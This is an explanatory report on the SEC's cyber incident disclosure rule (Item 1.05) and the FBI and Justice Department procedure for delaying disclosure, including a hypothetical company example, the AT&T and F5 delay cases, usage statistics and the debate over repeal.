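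A few weeks before the guidelines appeared, Justice Department and FBI officials informally named three factors they would consider: the victim's industry, the type of vulnerability and the type of attacker. As The Record reported in *FBI explains how companies can delay SEC cyber incident disclosures*, Eun Young Choi, a deputy assistant attorney general, said that a zero-day used by a foreign state was more likely to raise concern about disclosure than "a run-of-the-mill phishing attack," but that officials would decide case by case. These factors are only a rough guide because they describe the incident. Delay under the guidelines depends on the effect of disclosing it, and even a very harmful attack by a foreign state can be safe to disclose.

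An undefined standard lets the government respond to dangers that nobody listed. For example, the SEC suggested that bank regulators could seek a delay if news of an attack would threaten the financial system badly enough to endanger national security or public safety. A bank run caused by a filing does not fit well into any of the Justice Department's categories. But the Department described those categories only as the circumstances it expected, so it could probably still allow a delay.

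Companies have little to rely on when the Justice Department disagrees with them. The Department has sole discretion to decide whether a substantial risk exists and how long it will last, and its guidelines confer no legal rights. The guidelines may also change, because the Department has promised to reassess them once CISA completes its rules on confidential incident reports. CISA has sent the final version of those rules to the White House budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

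## How is a delay requested, decided, extended and ended?

A company that wants to delay its report to the SEC asks the FBI, which checks the request and refers it to the Justice Department, where the Attorney General makes the decision. If the Department finds that disclosure poses a substantial risk, it notifies the SEC in writing, and only then may the company miss its deadline. All of this has to happen within the four business days the company has to file.

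The SEC's rule did not explain how to ask for a delay. The FBI published instructions on December 6, 2023, and the Justice Department issued its guidelines on December 12. Later that week, just before most companies had to comply, the SEC's staff added four short answers, three of them about filing deadlines.

### Contacting the FBI

As Breheny, Fox and colleagues explained in *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance on Requesting Delayed Reporting* (2023), the FBI has a dedicated email address for delay requests. A company can also send its request through another agency, such as the Secret Service, CISA, the Defense Department or the agency that oversees cybersecurity in its sector. That agency passes the request to the FBI.

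The Justice Department suggests that companies contact the FBI "well before" they finish investigating an attack or assessing whether it is material. The FBI also recommends that public companies get to know the cyber squad at their local field office before an attack happens.

A company may consult the Justice Department, including the FBI, about a delay at any point. Under SEC staff interpretation 104B.04, doing so does not by itself make an incident material, so it does not by itself start the four-day clock. The law firm Debevoise (2023) noted that this reassurance helps only until the company submits a formal request, because the request has to state when the company determined that the incident was material. In practice, then, a company talks to the FBI informally while it assesses the attack and sends the formal request once it has determined that the attack is material.

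### What the request must contain

The FBI's 2023 guidance listed ten items:

- the company's name
- the date of the incident
- the date, time and time zone of the materiality determination
- whether the company is already in contact with the FBI or another agency about the incident, and with whom
- a detailed description of the incident, including its type, how the intruders got in, which systems or data they affected, and the effect on operations if known
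- any confirmed or suspected attackers
- the state of any repairs
- the street address, city and state where the incident occurred
- the people at the company whom the FBI should contact
- whether the company has asked for a delay before and, if so, when the Department last decided, on what grounds and for how long it allowed a delay

None of these items covers why disclosure would be dangerous, but the Justice Department bases its decision on that. In its guidelines, the Department asks for a separate "concise description" of the facts behind the company's belief that disclosure may pose a substantial risk, citing at least one of the Department's risk categories. A company that completed only the FBI's list could describe a very serious attack without giving the Department any reason to allow a delay.

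Tessaly Software, the invented company with an unpatched flaw in its remote-access program, would therefore need to explain how the intruders got in and also that no patch or workaround exists, that hospitals and water utilities use the program, and that other attackers could find the flaw if they knew where to look. It should probably also estimate when the patch will be ready, because the Department has to decide how long the delay should last.

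### Why the FBI refuses late requests

In its 2023 notice, the FBI told its staff not to process a delay request unless the company made it "concurrently" with its materiality determination, no matter how dangerous disclosure would be. The request must therefore give the time and time zone of that determination.

The main reason for the refusal is that the Attorney General has to act before the Form 8-K is due, and the FBI stresses that a decision needs lead time. If Tessaly determines on the afternoon of Tuesday, June 2, 2026, that its attack is material, its report is due on Monday, June 8. Sending the request at once gives the government nearly all of the four business days, while waiting until Friday leaves it only one. The refusal also stops companies from requesting a delay as an afterthought, for example because executives dislike a draft of the filing, though the FBI may not have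 had that in mind.

The FBI's rule could be harsh on a company that learns of the danger late. Tessaly might believe on Tuesday that a simple change of settings protects its customers, then discover on Thursday that it does not. The 2023 notice, read literally, would make Tessaly's request too late. A government agency might still be able to recommend a delay, because the guidelines tell agencies to act as soon as they see the danger, regardless of when the company made its determination.

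A well-prepared company can mostly avoid the problem by drafting the request while it is still assessing the attack, then sending it as soon as the responsible executives or directors decide the attack is material. It can't put off that decision to give the government more time, because the SEC requires companies to determine materiality without unreasonable delay.

### When an agency asks first

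When a government agency sees a danger in disclosure that the company does not, such as a threat to a planned arrest, it first consults the FBI and any other relevant agencies on whether to approach the company. If they approach it, they find out what it plans to disclose and when, and whether it would agree to wait. If the agency thinks a delay is justified and the company agrees, the agency contacts the Justice Department through the FBI, explains the reasons and recommends how long the delay should last.

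The company's agreement matters because Item 1.05(c) provides that the company "may delay" its disclosure but does not require it to. As Faegre Drinker's *DOJ & FBI Issue New Guidelines for Delayed Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2023) pointed out, the guidelines appear to leave the choice to the company, although most companies would probably seek a delay if the government warned them that disclosure would threaten national security or public safety. Item 1.05 would also allow a company to change its mind during a delay and file early, though other laws, such as those on classified information, might prevent it.

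### From the FBI to the Justice Department

The FBI planned to process each request within two hours, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's (2023) summary of the FBI's notice. Staff would confirm that the request came from a publicly traded company that had suffered a cyber incident, and that the company had made the request when it determined that the incident was material. They would also search the FBI's records for information about the incident. If the request passed the first two checks, they would refer it to the Justice Department.

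FBI field offices and program managers record the request on an internal form, the FD-1219, which several law enforcement offices help to approve. The FBI also runs "equity checks" to determine whether disclosure would harm another agency's work or reveal something that agency needs to protect. Where appropriate, it consults the Secret Service, CISA and the agencies responsible for particular sectors.

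Two hours seems too short for much of this consultation. The notice called the record search "initial," and the Justice Department also consults other agencies through the FBI when it makes its decision, so some of the checks probably continue after the referral. Besides the company's account, the referral must include the FBI's own evaluation of whether disclosure within the normal deadline would pose a substantial risk.

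The two-hour target covers only the FBI's part of the work. The guidelines set no target for the Justice Department other than the company's filing deadline.

On February 28, 2025, the FBI issued Policy Directive 1355D on these requests. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the letter in which five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, cites the directive and describes the same main steps as in 2023. The company contacts the FBI or one of the other agencies from the 2023 process and provides detailed information, and the FBI and the Justice Department quickly assess the request with other agencies. The only visible difference is in the wording. The letter states that companies must make contact "promptly" after determining materiality, whereas the 2023 notice required them to make the request at the same time as the determination. That may be a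 loose paraphrase, so it would be risky for a company to rely on it. The letter does not mention the two-hour target or the list of ten items, so it is unclear whether the FBI kept them. Most published law-firm advice dates from December 2023 and describes the older notice.

### The decision, and what happens without one

The guidelines allow authorized Justice Department officials to decide on the Attorney General's behalf. If they find a substantial risk, the Department sends the SEC a written notice specifying how long the delay will last. At or near the same time, it tells the company and any agency that recommended the delay about the decision and which parts of the required disclosure it covers. The SEC does not assess the risk itself at this stage.

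If the Department refuses or does not answer in time, the company must file by the original deadline. In interpretation 104B.01, the SEC staff explained that requesting a delay "does not change the registrant's filing obligation." For a delay to take effect, the Attorney General must make the determination and notify the SEC in writing before the report is due, so an encouraging phone call from an FBI agent is not enough.

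Tessaly must file by the end of Monday, June 8, if it has heard nothing from the Department, even if the Department would have agreed to a delay on Tuesday morning. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore advised companies to prepare the Form 8-K while they wait. Requiring companies to file by default protects investors from unapproved delays, but a dangerous disclosure can become public because officials were slow. The guidelines contain no way to pause the deadline while officials decide.

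The guidelines provide no appeal. An agency that recommended the delay and disagrees with a refusal can object immediately and, "time permitting," send more information, but the guidelines give the company no similar opportunity. A company that applied through the FBI or another agency could presumably ask that agency to object, but if the refusal came on Friday, June 5, they would have one business day left before the filing was due. A lawsuit could hardly finish by then.

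### How long a delay can last

The Attorney General sets the length of the first delay, which can last up to 30 days from the date the report was otherwise due, not from the materiality determination. If the risk continues, the Attorney General can extend the delay by up to 30 days. A final extension of up to 60 days is allowed only for national security and in "extraordinary circumstances," which brings the maximum total delay to 120 days.

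If Tessaly makes its determination on June 2, 2026, and receives the longest possible delays, its calendar looks like this:

| Stage | Ground | Last day of the delay | Filing deadline if there is no further delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | None | Monday, June 8 |
| First period, 30 days | National security or public safety | Wednesday, July 8 | Tuesday, July 14 |
| Second period, 30 days | National security or public safety | Friday, August 7 | Thursday, August 13 |
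| Final period, 60 days | National security only, in extraordinary circumstances | Tuesday, October 6 | Tuesday, October 13 |

The dates in the last column are based on interpretation 104B.02. If the Attorney General refuses a company's request for more time, or does not answer before the current delay expires, the company must file within four business days of the expiry. The October date allows for a federal holiday on October 12. Investors would learn of the attack at most 133 days after Tessaly decided that it mattered to them.

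The SEC staff wrote that answer for a company that had requested an extension. They did not discuss a company that let its delay expire without requesting one, so a cautious company might prefer to file on the last day of the delay in that case. They also did not say whether an extension would count if it arrived during the four extra days.

The rule limits the delays in "days" but sets the filing deadline in "business days," so the delay limits are in calendar days. Some published guides wrongly give them in business days. Faegre Drinker described delays of up to 30, 60 or 120 business days, and *SEC Cyber Reporting Mandates*, by the law firm Wiley, also referred to 120 business days. A company that counted 30 business days from June 8 would think its first delay lasted until July 22, two weeks too long.

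The Attorney General can also choose shorter periods, and a company doesn't seem able to use the leftover days later. If the first delay lasts only 14 days, until June 22, a full second period would end on July 22 and a full final period on September 20. That is 104 days after the original deadline, not 120. The rule provides for only one additional period before the final one, so the Department can't make up the other 16 days by adding another short extension between them.

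### Asking for an extension

Even if nothing has changed since the first decision, the company or an agency must ask the FBI for an extension at least five business days before the first delay period ends. If Tessaly's delay expires on July 8, 2026, the request is due by Tuesday, June 30, because Friday, July 3, is a federal holiday. The request must describe the continuing danger and estimate how long it will last.

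For the final period, the guidelines set no number of days and say only that the company or agency should inform the FBI and the Department "as soon as possible." The request has to describe the extraordinary circumstances, which neither the rule nor the guidelines define. Protecting a confidential source inside a foreign intelligence service might justify such a long delay, but an unpatched flaw rarely would. Tessaly, for example, expects to finish its patch in two weeks.

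The guidelines are inconsistent about this last period. They quote the SEC's rule, which mentions only national security, and call for a description of the risk to national security. But they then provide that the Department will notify the SEC if disclosure continues to pose a substantial risk "to national security or public safety." The wording appears to be carried over from the earlier periods. The guidelines have no regulatory effect, so they cannot widen the SEC's rule. If disclosure endangers only public safety, Tessaly's delay under Item 1.05(c) cannot continue past August 7.

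After the final period, the SEC decides whether to extend the delay by issuing an exemptive order. The Attorney General must first indicate that a further delay is necessary. This is the only stage at which the SEC can reject a delay that the Attorney General supports. Item 1.05(c) sets no maximum length for a delay under such an order and no deadline for the SEC to answer. If the SEC had not acted by October 6, Tessaly would presumably have to file by October 13, although the staff's answers do not address that case directly.

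### Ending a delay early

A delay can end before the date in the Attorney General's notice. During the delay, the agency that recommended it must tell the company to report any new information relevant to the danger of disclosure. If that agency concludes that disclosure is no longer dangerous, it notifies the Justice Department through the FBI. If the Department agrees, it informs the agency, the SEC and the company in writing.

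Under interpretation 104B.03, the company has four business days from that notice to file. Suppose Tessaly has a delay until July 8 but releases its patch on June 18, and the Department gives notice on Monday, June 22. Tessaly must file by Friday, June 26, twelve days before the delay would have expired. It should therefore keep its draft report up to date throughout the delay.

News reports could also remove the reason for a delay, for example by revealing to an intruder that the company has discovered the intrusion. The guidelines do not mention leaks, but a leak would be the kind of new information that the company has to report. The leak would not end the delay by itself, because the company can rely on the Attorney General's determination until it expires or the Department withdraws it. The Department might also decide that publishing the facts that did not leak would still be dangerous.

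### What a delay does not cover

A delay under Item 1.05(c) postpones only the disclosure that Item 1.05 requires. It doesn't permit directors or employees to trade on what they know. The SEC noted in the Federal Register that people with a duty of trust to the company may not trade while they hold material nonpublic information. Directors and officers can defend against an insider trading charge by showing that they traded under a plan adopted in advance. But when they adopt the plan, they must certify in writing that they are unaware of any such information, which a director who knows about the undisclosed attack could not honestly do.

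The company may also have to publish other reports during the delay. If Tessaly's quarter ends on June 30, its quarterly report will be due in the first half of August, when a long delay could still be in effect. Item 1.05(c) does not postpone that report, and SEC rules require it to include whatever is necessary to keep its statements from being misleading. Tessaly would have to describe its sales and risks without revealing the attack or misleading investors, which could be difficult if customers had already begun to leave. The Justice Department's guidelines contain no advice on this, and they specifically avoid describing every situation in which the law might require a company to disclose an attack.

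The SEC reminded companies that they may have a duty to correct an earlier statement that was untrue when they made it, and Item 1.05(c) does not suspend that duty. The duty could arise, for example, if a company told investors in April that it had suffered no serious breach, then discovered in June that intruders were already in its systems when it said so.

A delay also does not release the company from telling customers, patients or other people whose data the attackers took. A hospital company with a delay from the Attorney General would still have to notify its patients on time, unless a law enforcement official separately asked it to wait under the federal health-privacy rule. State laws might require further requests. If the purpose of the delay is to keep the attack secret, the company and the FBI need to arrange all of these delays together, because a letter to thousands of patients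 would reveal the attack just as a Form 8-K would.

Confidential reports to the government are usually still due too. SIFMA counts at least ten such federal reporting requirements for financial institutions alone. There is less reason to delay these reports because they do not alert attackers as a public filing does. The agencies that receive them may also be best able to judge whether the public disclosure should wait.

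## How often has the delay been used, and in which cases?

Two companies have stated in SEC filings that the Justice Department allowed them to delay disclosure under Item 1.05(c): AT&T in 2024, and F5, which makes equipment and software for managing network traffic, in 2025. No other company appears to have reported such a delay in its filings. The Department has probably allowed other delays, because in June 2024, over a year before F5's, one of its senior officials referred to delays for more than one company.

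Filings do not show how many companies have asked for a delay. If the Department refuses, the company has to file on time, and its report looks like any other. A company that gets a delay doesn't have to mention it either, because Item 1.05(a) requires only a description of the incident and its impact. AT&T and F5 presumably mentioned theirs to explain why they filed so long after discovering the attacks.

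### What officials have disclosed

The main official statement came from Matthew Olsen, then assistant attorney general for national security, whose office handles these decisions for the Attorney General. He spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* conference in early June 2024, less than six months after most companies had to start complying. He said the Justice Department had delayed companies' disclosures "on a number of occasions" because publicity would create substantial risks and raise national security concerns, according to the newspaper's report, quoted by Ervine (2024) in *Cybersecurity*. Olsen gave no figure, but the newspaper described the exception as having been used "several times."

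AT&T is the only company now known to have had a delay by then. The Department's two determinations for AT&T could account for two of the "occasions," but the newspaper wrote of companies in the plural. Any delay in force when Olsen spoke would have ended by about mid-October 2024, unless the SEC extended it by exemptive order. So unless the newspaper's wording was imprecise, at least one other company received a delay and then either filed without mentioning it or never filed under Item 1.05.

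None of the Justice Department, the FBI and the SEC seems to have published a count of requests, approvals or refusals since then. The FBI could probably produce one, because its staff record each request on an internal form.

Two days after the SEC adopted the rule, Lynn (2023), a securities lawyer, predicted on a website for corporate lawyers that companies would rarely invoke the exception, because few breaches would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Ervine, writing on the same site a year later, thought that the government's December 2023 guidance had eased much of the doubt about whether companies could use the procedure in practice. She also thought it was useful for companies to know that some precedent now existed. But Olsen's statement gave no names or reasons, so companies could learn from it only that approval was possible.

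### AT&T, 2024

On April 19, 2024, AT&T learned that someone claimed to have copied its call logs. According to its later filing, intruders had entered an AT&T workspace on another company's cloud platform and taken files between April 14 and April 25, so the theft continued for six days after AT&T first heard of it. Board Cybersecurity (2025), a website that tracks such incidents, reproduces the filing in full.

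The files held records of the calls and texts of nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers, and of customers of smaller phone companies that use its network. They covered May 1 to October 31, 2022, and one day in January 2023. They listed the numbers each customer's phone had been in contact with, how often, and the total length of the calls for a day or month. Some records also identified the cell site a phone had used, which can reveal roughly where its owner was.

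The stolen files did not contain customers' names, Social Security numbers, or the content of calls or texts. But AT&T acknowledged that people can often find the name behind a phone number with publicly available online tools.

The Justice Department determined on May 9, and again on June 5, that a delay was warranted. AT&T filed its report on July 12, twelve weeks after learning of the theft, and described the filing as timely.

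AT&T did not explain in the filing why earlier disclosure would have been dangerous. It wrote that it was working with law enforcement "in its efforts to arrest those involved" and understood that the authorities had apprehended at least one person. A delay to protect planned arrests would fit one of the Department's categories. AT&T did not date the arrest, so it is unclear whether the arrest happened during the delay or whether secrecy helped.

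The kind of data stolen may also have been a reason for the delay. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of who called whom to work out whom an FBI agent or a diplomat had been talking to. When AT&T filed, it did not believe the data was publicly available. If the thieves had not yet sold the records, publicity could have attracted buyers or persuaded the thieves that the files were worth more than they had thought. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the Department might have worried about disclosure even though the thieves had already boasted about the theft.

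Four days after the filing, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, one from each party, sent AT&T's chief executive eight questions, the last of which was why the company had delayed public notice and when it had told law enforcement. In their letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2024), they linked the theft to a series of break-ins at customers of the cloud company Snowflake. They cited the security firm Mandiant, which believed that the attackers had targeted about 160 other organizations and had used stolen passwords, some of them years old, to get into accounts without multi-factor authentication.

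The senators did not mention the Justice Department's determinations in their letter, although AT&T had reported them in the filing the senators cited. It was still reasonable to ask AT&T about the delay, because Item 1.05(c) permits a company to delay disclosure but does not require it to.

Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to the Attorney General on August 2 to ask why the Justice Department had delayed disclosure for nearly two months, who was responsible for the attack, and whether they had been held to account. He also asked whether the Department was a victim. He wrote that the breach affected over 90 million people and that the stolen records might include those of federal agencies. If they included the Department's own records, it was deciding when the public would learn about a theft of its own information. The Department could have had an excellent reason for a delay if the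 records exposed investigators or their sources. But it would also have had an interest in avoiding embarrassment, and outsiders have no way to judge which mattered more.

### Was the AT&T theft material?

According to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), SEC staff sent 14 comment letters about Item 1.05 reports between May 24 and July 26, 2024, as part of a general review of such filings. The letter to AT&T, dated July 26, asked why the company had used Item 1.05. AT&T answered on July 31, and the staff closed the matter on August 19 with an unusually long letter. Debevoise says the staff did not object to the delay itself.

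They did reject AT&T's view that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose. AT&T wrote in its filing that the theft had not materially affected its operations and was not reasonably likely to materially affect its finances. Debevoise quotes AT&T as saying it had not yet determined the effect on its finances. This does not match the filing, so Debevoise's account of the letters may also be imprecise in places.

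The disagreement affects whether AT&T needed the delay at all. If the theft was not material, the SEC's rule did not require AT&T to report it, so there was nothing for the Attorney General to delay. If it was material, the SEC staff's view was that AT&T should have explained the material impact.

AT&T may simply have been cautious. The theft affected nearly all its wireless customers, and a company that wrongly treats such an incident as immaterial risks a later SEC investigation. By treating it as material and requesting a delay, AT&T protected itself against that risk while the investigation into the theft continued.

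### F5, 2025

F5's main product line, BIG-IP, directs traffic to websites and business applications and controls who can reach them. F5 reported in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it learned on August 9, 2025, that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had gained access to some of its systems. F5 did not name the country.

The intruder had kept long-term access to F5's BIG-IP development environment and to a platform where the company's engineers store technical knowledge, and had copied files from both. Some files contained parts of the BIG-IP source code, and some described vulnerabilities that F5 was working on and had not yet disclosed. A few contained details of how particular customers had set up their systems.

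An attacker who has source code can look for new flaws by reading the program instead of probing it from outside, and notes on undisclosed vulnerabilities make even that search unnecessary. F5 wrote that it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or would let an attacker run code remotely, and that it knew of nobody exploiting its undisclosed flaws. It also had no evidence that the intruder had altered its software before it reached customers, and outside security firms had checked this conclusion.

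The Justice Department determined on September 12 that a delay was warranted, and F5 filed its disclosure on October 15. By then F5 believed it had contained the intruder, but it was still investigating.

Like AT&T, F5 did not explain why disclosure would have been dangerous, but the reason is easier to guess. Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident* (2025), a law firm's note from the following week, reported that internet scans had found more than 260,000 exposed F5 systems worldwide, about 90 percent of them running one of two BIG-IP modules. F5's security update that October covered 44 newly listed vulnerabilities, including one that let attackers bypass a login check and two that let them gain extra privileges, all rated between 8 and 9 on a ten-point severity scale. If F5 had announced the theft in September, other attackers would have known to examine BIG-IP for flaws while F5 was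 still preparing fixes.

F5's position was therefore much like that of Tessaly Software, the invented company with an unpatched flaw in its remote-access program. The main difference is that F5's intruder already had the information that made disclosure dangerous, so a delay could only keep other attackers from looking for the same flaws, and perhaps keep the intruder from learning that F5 had noticed it and was removing it.

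F5 reported that the incident had not materially affected its operations and that it was still evaluating the financial effect. Investors, however, seemed to consider the theft important. F5's shares were down 13.2 percent five trading days after the filing, according to edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a commercial catalogue of Item 1.05 reports. AT&T's had risen 1.4 percent in the five trading days after its own filing.

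Senator Bill Cassidy (2025) wrote to F5's chief executive on October 27 as part of an investigation of cybersecurity threats by the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

### The two timelines

AT&T waited longer than F5 in total, but F5 took longer to reach the point at which the Justice Department allowed a delay.

| | AT&T | F5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company learned of the attack | April 19, 2024 | August 9, 2025 |
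| First determination by the Justice Department | May 9, 2024 | September 12, 2025 |
| Second determination | June 5, 2024 | None reported |
| Filing under Item 1.05 | July 12, 2024 | October 15, 2025 |
| Days from discovery to first determination | 20 | 34 |
| Days from first determination to filing | 64 | 33 |
| Days from discovery to filing | 84 | 67 |

Neither company said when it determined that its attack was material, but the rule limits the possible dates. The Department has to notify the SEC before the report is due. If AT&T complied, its report was due no earlier than May 9, so it made its materiality determination no earlier than Friday, May 3. By the same reasoning, F5 made its determination no earlier than Monday, September 8. A company normally requests a delay when it makes that determination, so both had probably done so by the day the Department decided.

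AT&T therefore seems to have taken between two and three weeks to decide that the theft was material, and F5 a month or slightly more. The official delay accounts for about two months of the 84 days between AT&T's discovery and disclosure, but only about half of F5's 67. Counting from discovery overstates how long the Department kept F5's investors waiting, because the first month passed before any delay was necessary.

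A month is a long time under a rule that requires companies to determine materiality "without unreasonable delay," but F5 may have been justified in taking it. The company had to establish what a skilled intruder had copied over a long period, and whether the attack was material probably depended on what it found.

AT&T's dates fit two full 30-day delay periods almost exactly. If the company determined on Tuesday, May 7, that the theft was material, its report was originally due on May 13, and the two periods would have ended on July 12, the day it filed. Other dates that week fit nearly as well. After two periods, only the final one, for national security, remained. AT&T was still helping the authorities pursue arrests when it filed, so the delay may have ended because time ran out rather than because the danger was over.

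F5 filed 33 days after the only reported determination in its case. That is consistent with the 30-day limit because the period runs from the date the report was originally due, which could have been as late as September 18.

### How many companies have filed under Item 1.05?

The two known delays involve about 4 percent of the companies that have filed under Item 1.05. By mid-June 2026, edgar.tools had found 71 such reports, including amendments, from 48 companies. At least five more companies, among them Amgen and the student-loan company Navient, filed in the following two months, which barely changes the share.

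Debevoise counted 26 companies up to the end of 2024, the same number that edgar.tools lists for that period. But compliancehub.wiki (2026) reported that a May 2026 Debevoise update found only 29. That would mean just three additional companies in more than sixteen months, while edgar.tools lists about twenty by name. The figure of 29 may cover a different period or leave out some filers, and the higher count from edgar.tools is more likely to be right. If 29 were right, the two known delays would be about 7 percent of filers.

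Many of these companies never needed a delay because they were not reporting material harm. Of the 26 in Debevoise's count, seven identified a material impact in their first report, two more did so in an amendment, and the other 17 never did. Some companies filed under Item 1.05 out of caution in the first months of the rule. Seventeen companies had used it before May 2024, when the SEC's staff asked companies to reserve it for material incidents, and only nine more used it in the rest of that year.

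edgar.tools counted 15 filings in the first quarter of 2024 and about two or three incidents a month after that. At 4 percent of filers, the known delays amount to roughly one every year and a half.

### Why two is a minimum

The share of companies that have had a delay could be higher than 4 percent but not much lower, because the filings show only some of the delays. A company whose delay is still in force has not filed yet, and one that has filed may not have mentioned its delay. A delay can also cover only part of a report, in which case the company files on time and adds the rest later in an amendment. Half of the companies in Debevoise's count amended their reports, mostly to add details about the attack, its impact or the repairs, and an amendment after a partial delay could look the same.

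Outsiders can't reliably find hidden delays by looking for late reports either. To tell whether a report is late, they need to know when the company determined that the incident was material, and companies rarely disclose that date. Only 12 of the 71 filings in the edgar.tools catalogue include it. Nine of those 12 met the four-day deadline. The other three may have had a delay, been filed late, or been misread by the AI that the catalogue uses to extract such details.

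Disclosure times limit how many long delays could be hidden. Debevoise found that the companies it counted took an average of 7.88 business days, and a median of 4.5, to disclose an attack after detecting it. AT&T took 57. If Debevoise included AT&T, that company accounts for more than a quarter of the total days, and the other 25 averaged about six business days. A few of those 25 could have had month-long delays, but not as many as ten. Shorter or partial delays could be more common because they would hardly affect the average.

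This estimate fits Olsen's statement fairly well, since "a number of occasions" by June 2024 could mean three or four determinations, including AT&T's two. But the statement covers only the first year of filings, and there is no similar check on the estimate for 2025 and 2026.

### What low use could mean

Disclosure may rarely be dangerous, as the Justice Department expected. In about two-thirds of Item 1.05 filings, the company reported that the attack had disrupted its operations. A delay would hide little in such cases, because customers and suppliers usually notice when a company stops shipping goods or taking orders, and an attacker who shuts down a company's systems knows the company will notice. According to edgar.tools, about a fifth of the filings concerned ransomware, where the attacker normally makes itself known by demanding a ransom.

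Attacks by foreign states are more likely to raise national security concerns, but few companies have reported them. Three of the 26 companies in Debevoise's count initially suspected a foreign state, but one later corrected its report to blame a criminal group. The other two identified the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, which the US government links to Russian intelligence. Neither is known to have received a delay, which fits the Department's focus on the effect of disclosure.

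Disclosure may also be dangerous more often, but the procedure deters companies from requesting a delay. The law firm Wiley predicted in *SEC Cyber Reporting Mandates* that such a narrow option for delay would be unlikely to help many victims meaningfully. Nearly half of the companies in Debevoise's count filed within four business days of detecting the attack. A company moving that fast has little time to find out how the intruder got in, explain to the FBI why publicity would be dangerous, and wait for an answer. AT&T and F5 each had at least two weeks between discovering the attack and needing a decision. AT&T is also one of the largest companies in the country, and F5 was already working with federal agencies on the attack. A smaller company without lawyers who know the procedure might not request a delay. But quick filing is weak evidence that the procedure deters anyone, because a company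 with nothing dangerous to disclose would also file quickly.

A company can also gain time more easily by assessing materiality slowly than by asking the Attorney General, because the four-day clock starts only when the assessment is finished. Dragging out the assessment just to stay silent would break the rule, but outsiders would struggle to detect this if the company also had real questions to investigate. As of May 2026, the SEC had not brought any enforcement action over a late Item 1.05 report, according to compliancehub.wiki.

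Finally, many dangerous incidents may never be material, such as a foreign intelligence service's foothold in a minor subsidiary. A company with such an incident needs no delay and would not appear in any count. Companies also disclose many incidents without reporting them as material. According to Debevoise, 34 companies reported an attack under Item 8.01 in 2024, more than had used Item 1.05 since the rule took effect. By May 2026, compliancehub.wiki's figure for Item 8.01 was 50, and only five companies had used both items. Because Item 8.01 is voluntary, a company that fears publicity can usually just wait.

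The SEC staff's exchange with AT&T may lead more companies to decide that a similar theft is not material and therefore requires neither a report nor a delay. AT&T treated a theft as material, requested a delay, and then had to defend its use of Item 1.05 because it expected no material impact.

If the FBI published the number of requests, it would be easier to tell some of these explanations apart. Many requests and few approvals would mean that companies see dangers the Department does not consider substantial. Very few requests would suggest either that dangerous cases are rare or that companies don't think it worth asking. The figure would not help with incidents companies judge immaterial, because they have no reason to request a delay for those.

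## Does the delay serve companies, investors and customers?

Most companies have had to comply with Item 1.05 for almost three years, but nobody seems to have shown that a filing led to a second attack, or measured how much a delay harms investors and customers. Critics and defenders of the rule rely on a few cases, some indirect statistics and many unsupported claims. Five banking and securities associations want the SEC to abolish the disclosure requirement, partly because they think the delay is too hard to get. Consumer groups and some investor groups want to keep the 2023 rules. As of early December 2026, the SEC appears not to have proposed any change to Item 1.05.

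### The case for repeal

On May 22, 2025, the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute, the Independent Community Bankers of America, the Institute of International Bankers and SIFMA petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), the groups argued that the "complex and narrow" delay interferes with incident response and police investigations, and that public filings undercut confidential reporting to the government, confuse the market, help extortionists, cause trouble with insurers and plaintiffs, and discourage employees from discussing attacks frankly. They repeated most of these arguments in April 2026, after the SEC asked for comments on Regulation S-K, its main set of rules on the content of company filings.

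The objection about confidential reporting has some merit. When a bank reports an attack privately, agencies can warn other likely victims what to look for. SIFMA argues that the four-day limit leaves too little time for this before the attackers learn they have been detected. By Debevoise's count, half of the companies that filed in the first year did so within four and a half business days of detecting the attack, which gives an agency about a week. But the deadline runs from when a company determines that the attack is material, so many of those companies filed sooner than the rule required.

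The associations' other complaints are harder to check. They warn that insurers may use an early filing to deny coverage, but their 2026 letter names no insurer that has done so. They also fear lawsuits over early statements that turn out to be wrong. Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), from four consumer, privacy and security groups, cites a security executive who said that no lawsuit had resulted from the disclosure rules by February 2025. That was only fourteen months after most companies had to comply, and securities lawsuits can take longer to appear. Staying silent also carries legal risk. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' liability, a study showing prolonged share-price weakness after breaches could help plaintiffs who sue over omissions as well as misstatements.

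The two sides mostly don't answer each other's arguments about frank discussion inside companies. The associations worry that employees will avoid writing down their concerns in case the SEC later reads them. Consumer Reports pointed to the SEC staff's June 2024 statement, which explains how companies can share information with business partners but does little to reassure an employee who fears an investigation. Neither side offered an example.

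### Is the procedure too hard to use?

The associations are right that the SEC delay is narrower than the delays allowed by most state breach laws, which let the police postpone notice to protect an investigation. They are also right that a company has to request the delay while it still knows little about the attack, and that officials have to judge the danger of disclosure from the same preliminary facts.

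The associations have not documented the harm. SIFMA wrote that the procedure burdens companies "without reliably preventing harmful disclosures" and cited the associations' experience over the previous 18 months. The letter describes no request that the Justice Department refused or answered too late, and no dangerous filing that followed. Individual banks may have good reason not to identify themselves, but the associations could have surveyed their members and published how many had asked for a delay and how many had got one.

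They say that small companies suffer most because they lack the staff to handle a request during an emergency. This is plausible, and the two companies known to have had delays, AT&T and F5, are both large. But two cases are weak evidence, and a company needs much of the information the FBI asks for anyway, to decide whether an attack is material. A small company would probably struggle most to explain why publication would endanger other people, because it may not know enough about how attackers behave.

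In their 2026 letter, the associations added a concern that government shutdowns could leave too few officials to decide in time. They called these difficulties "potential" and gave no example. Officials who handle urgent national security matters usually keep working through a shutdown, which limits the problem. If they did fail to answer, the company would have to file on time, and the shutdown would hurt whoever the disclosure endangered.

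The associations also claimed in SIFMA's 2025 press release, *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections*, that delay requests divert the authorities from more pressing work. The diversion is trivial if few companies apply, but the government has not published how many do.

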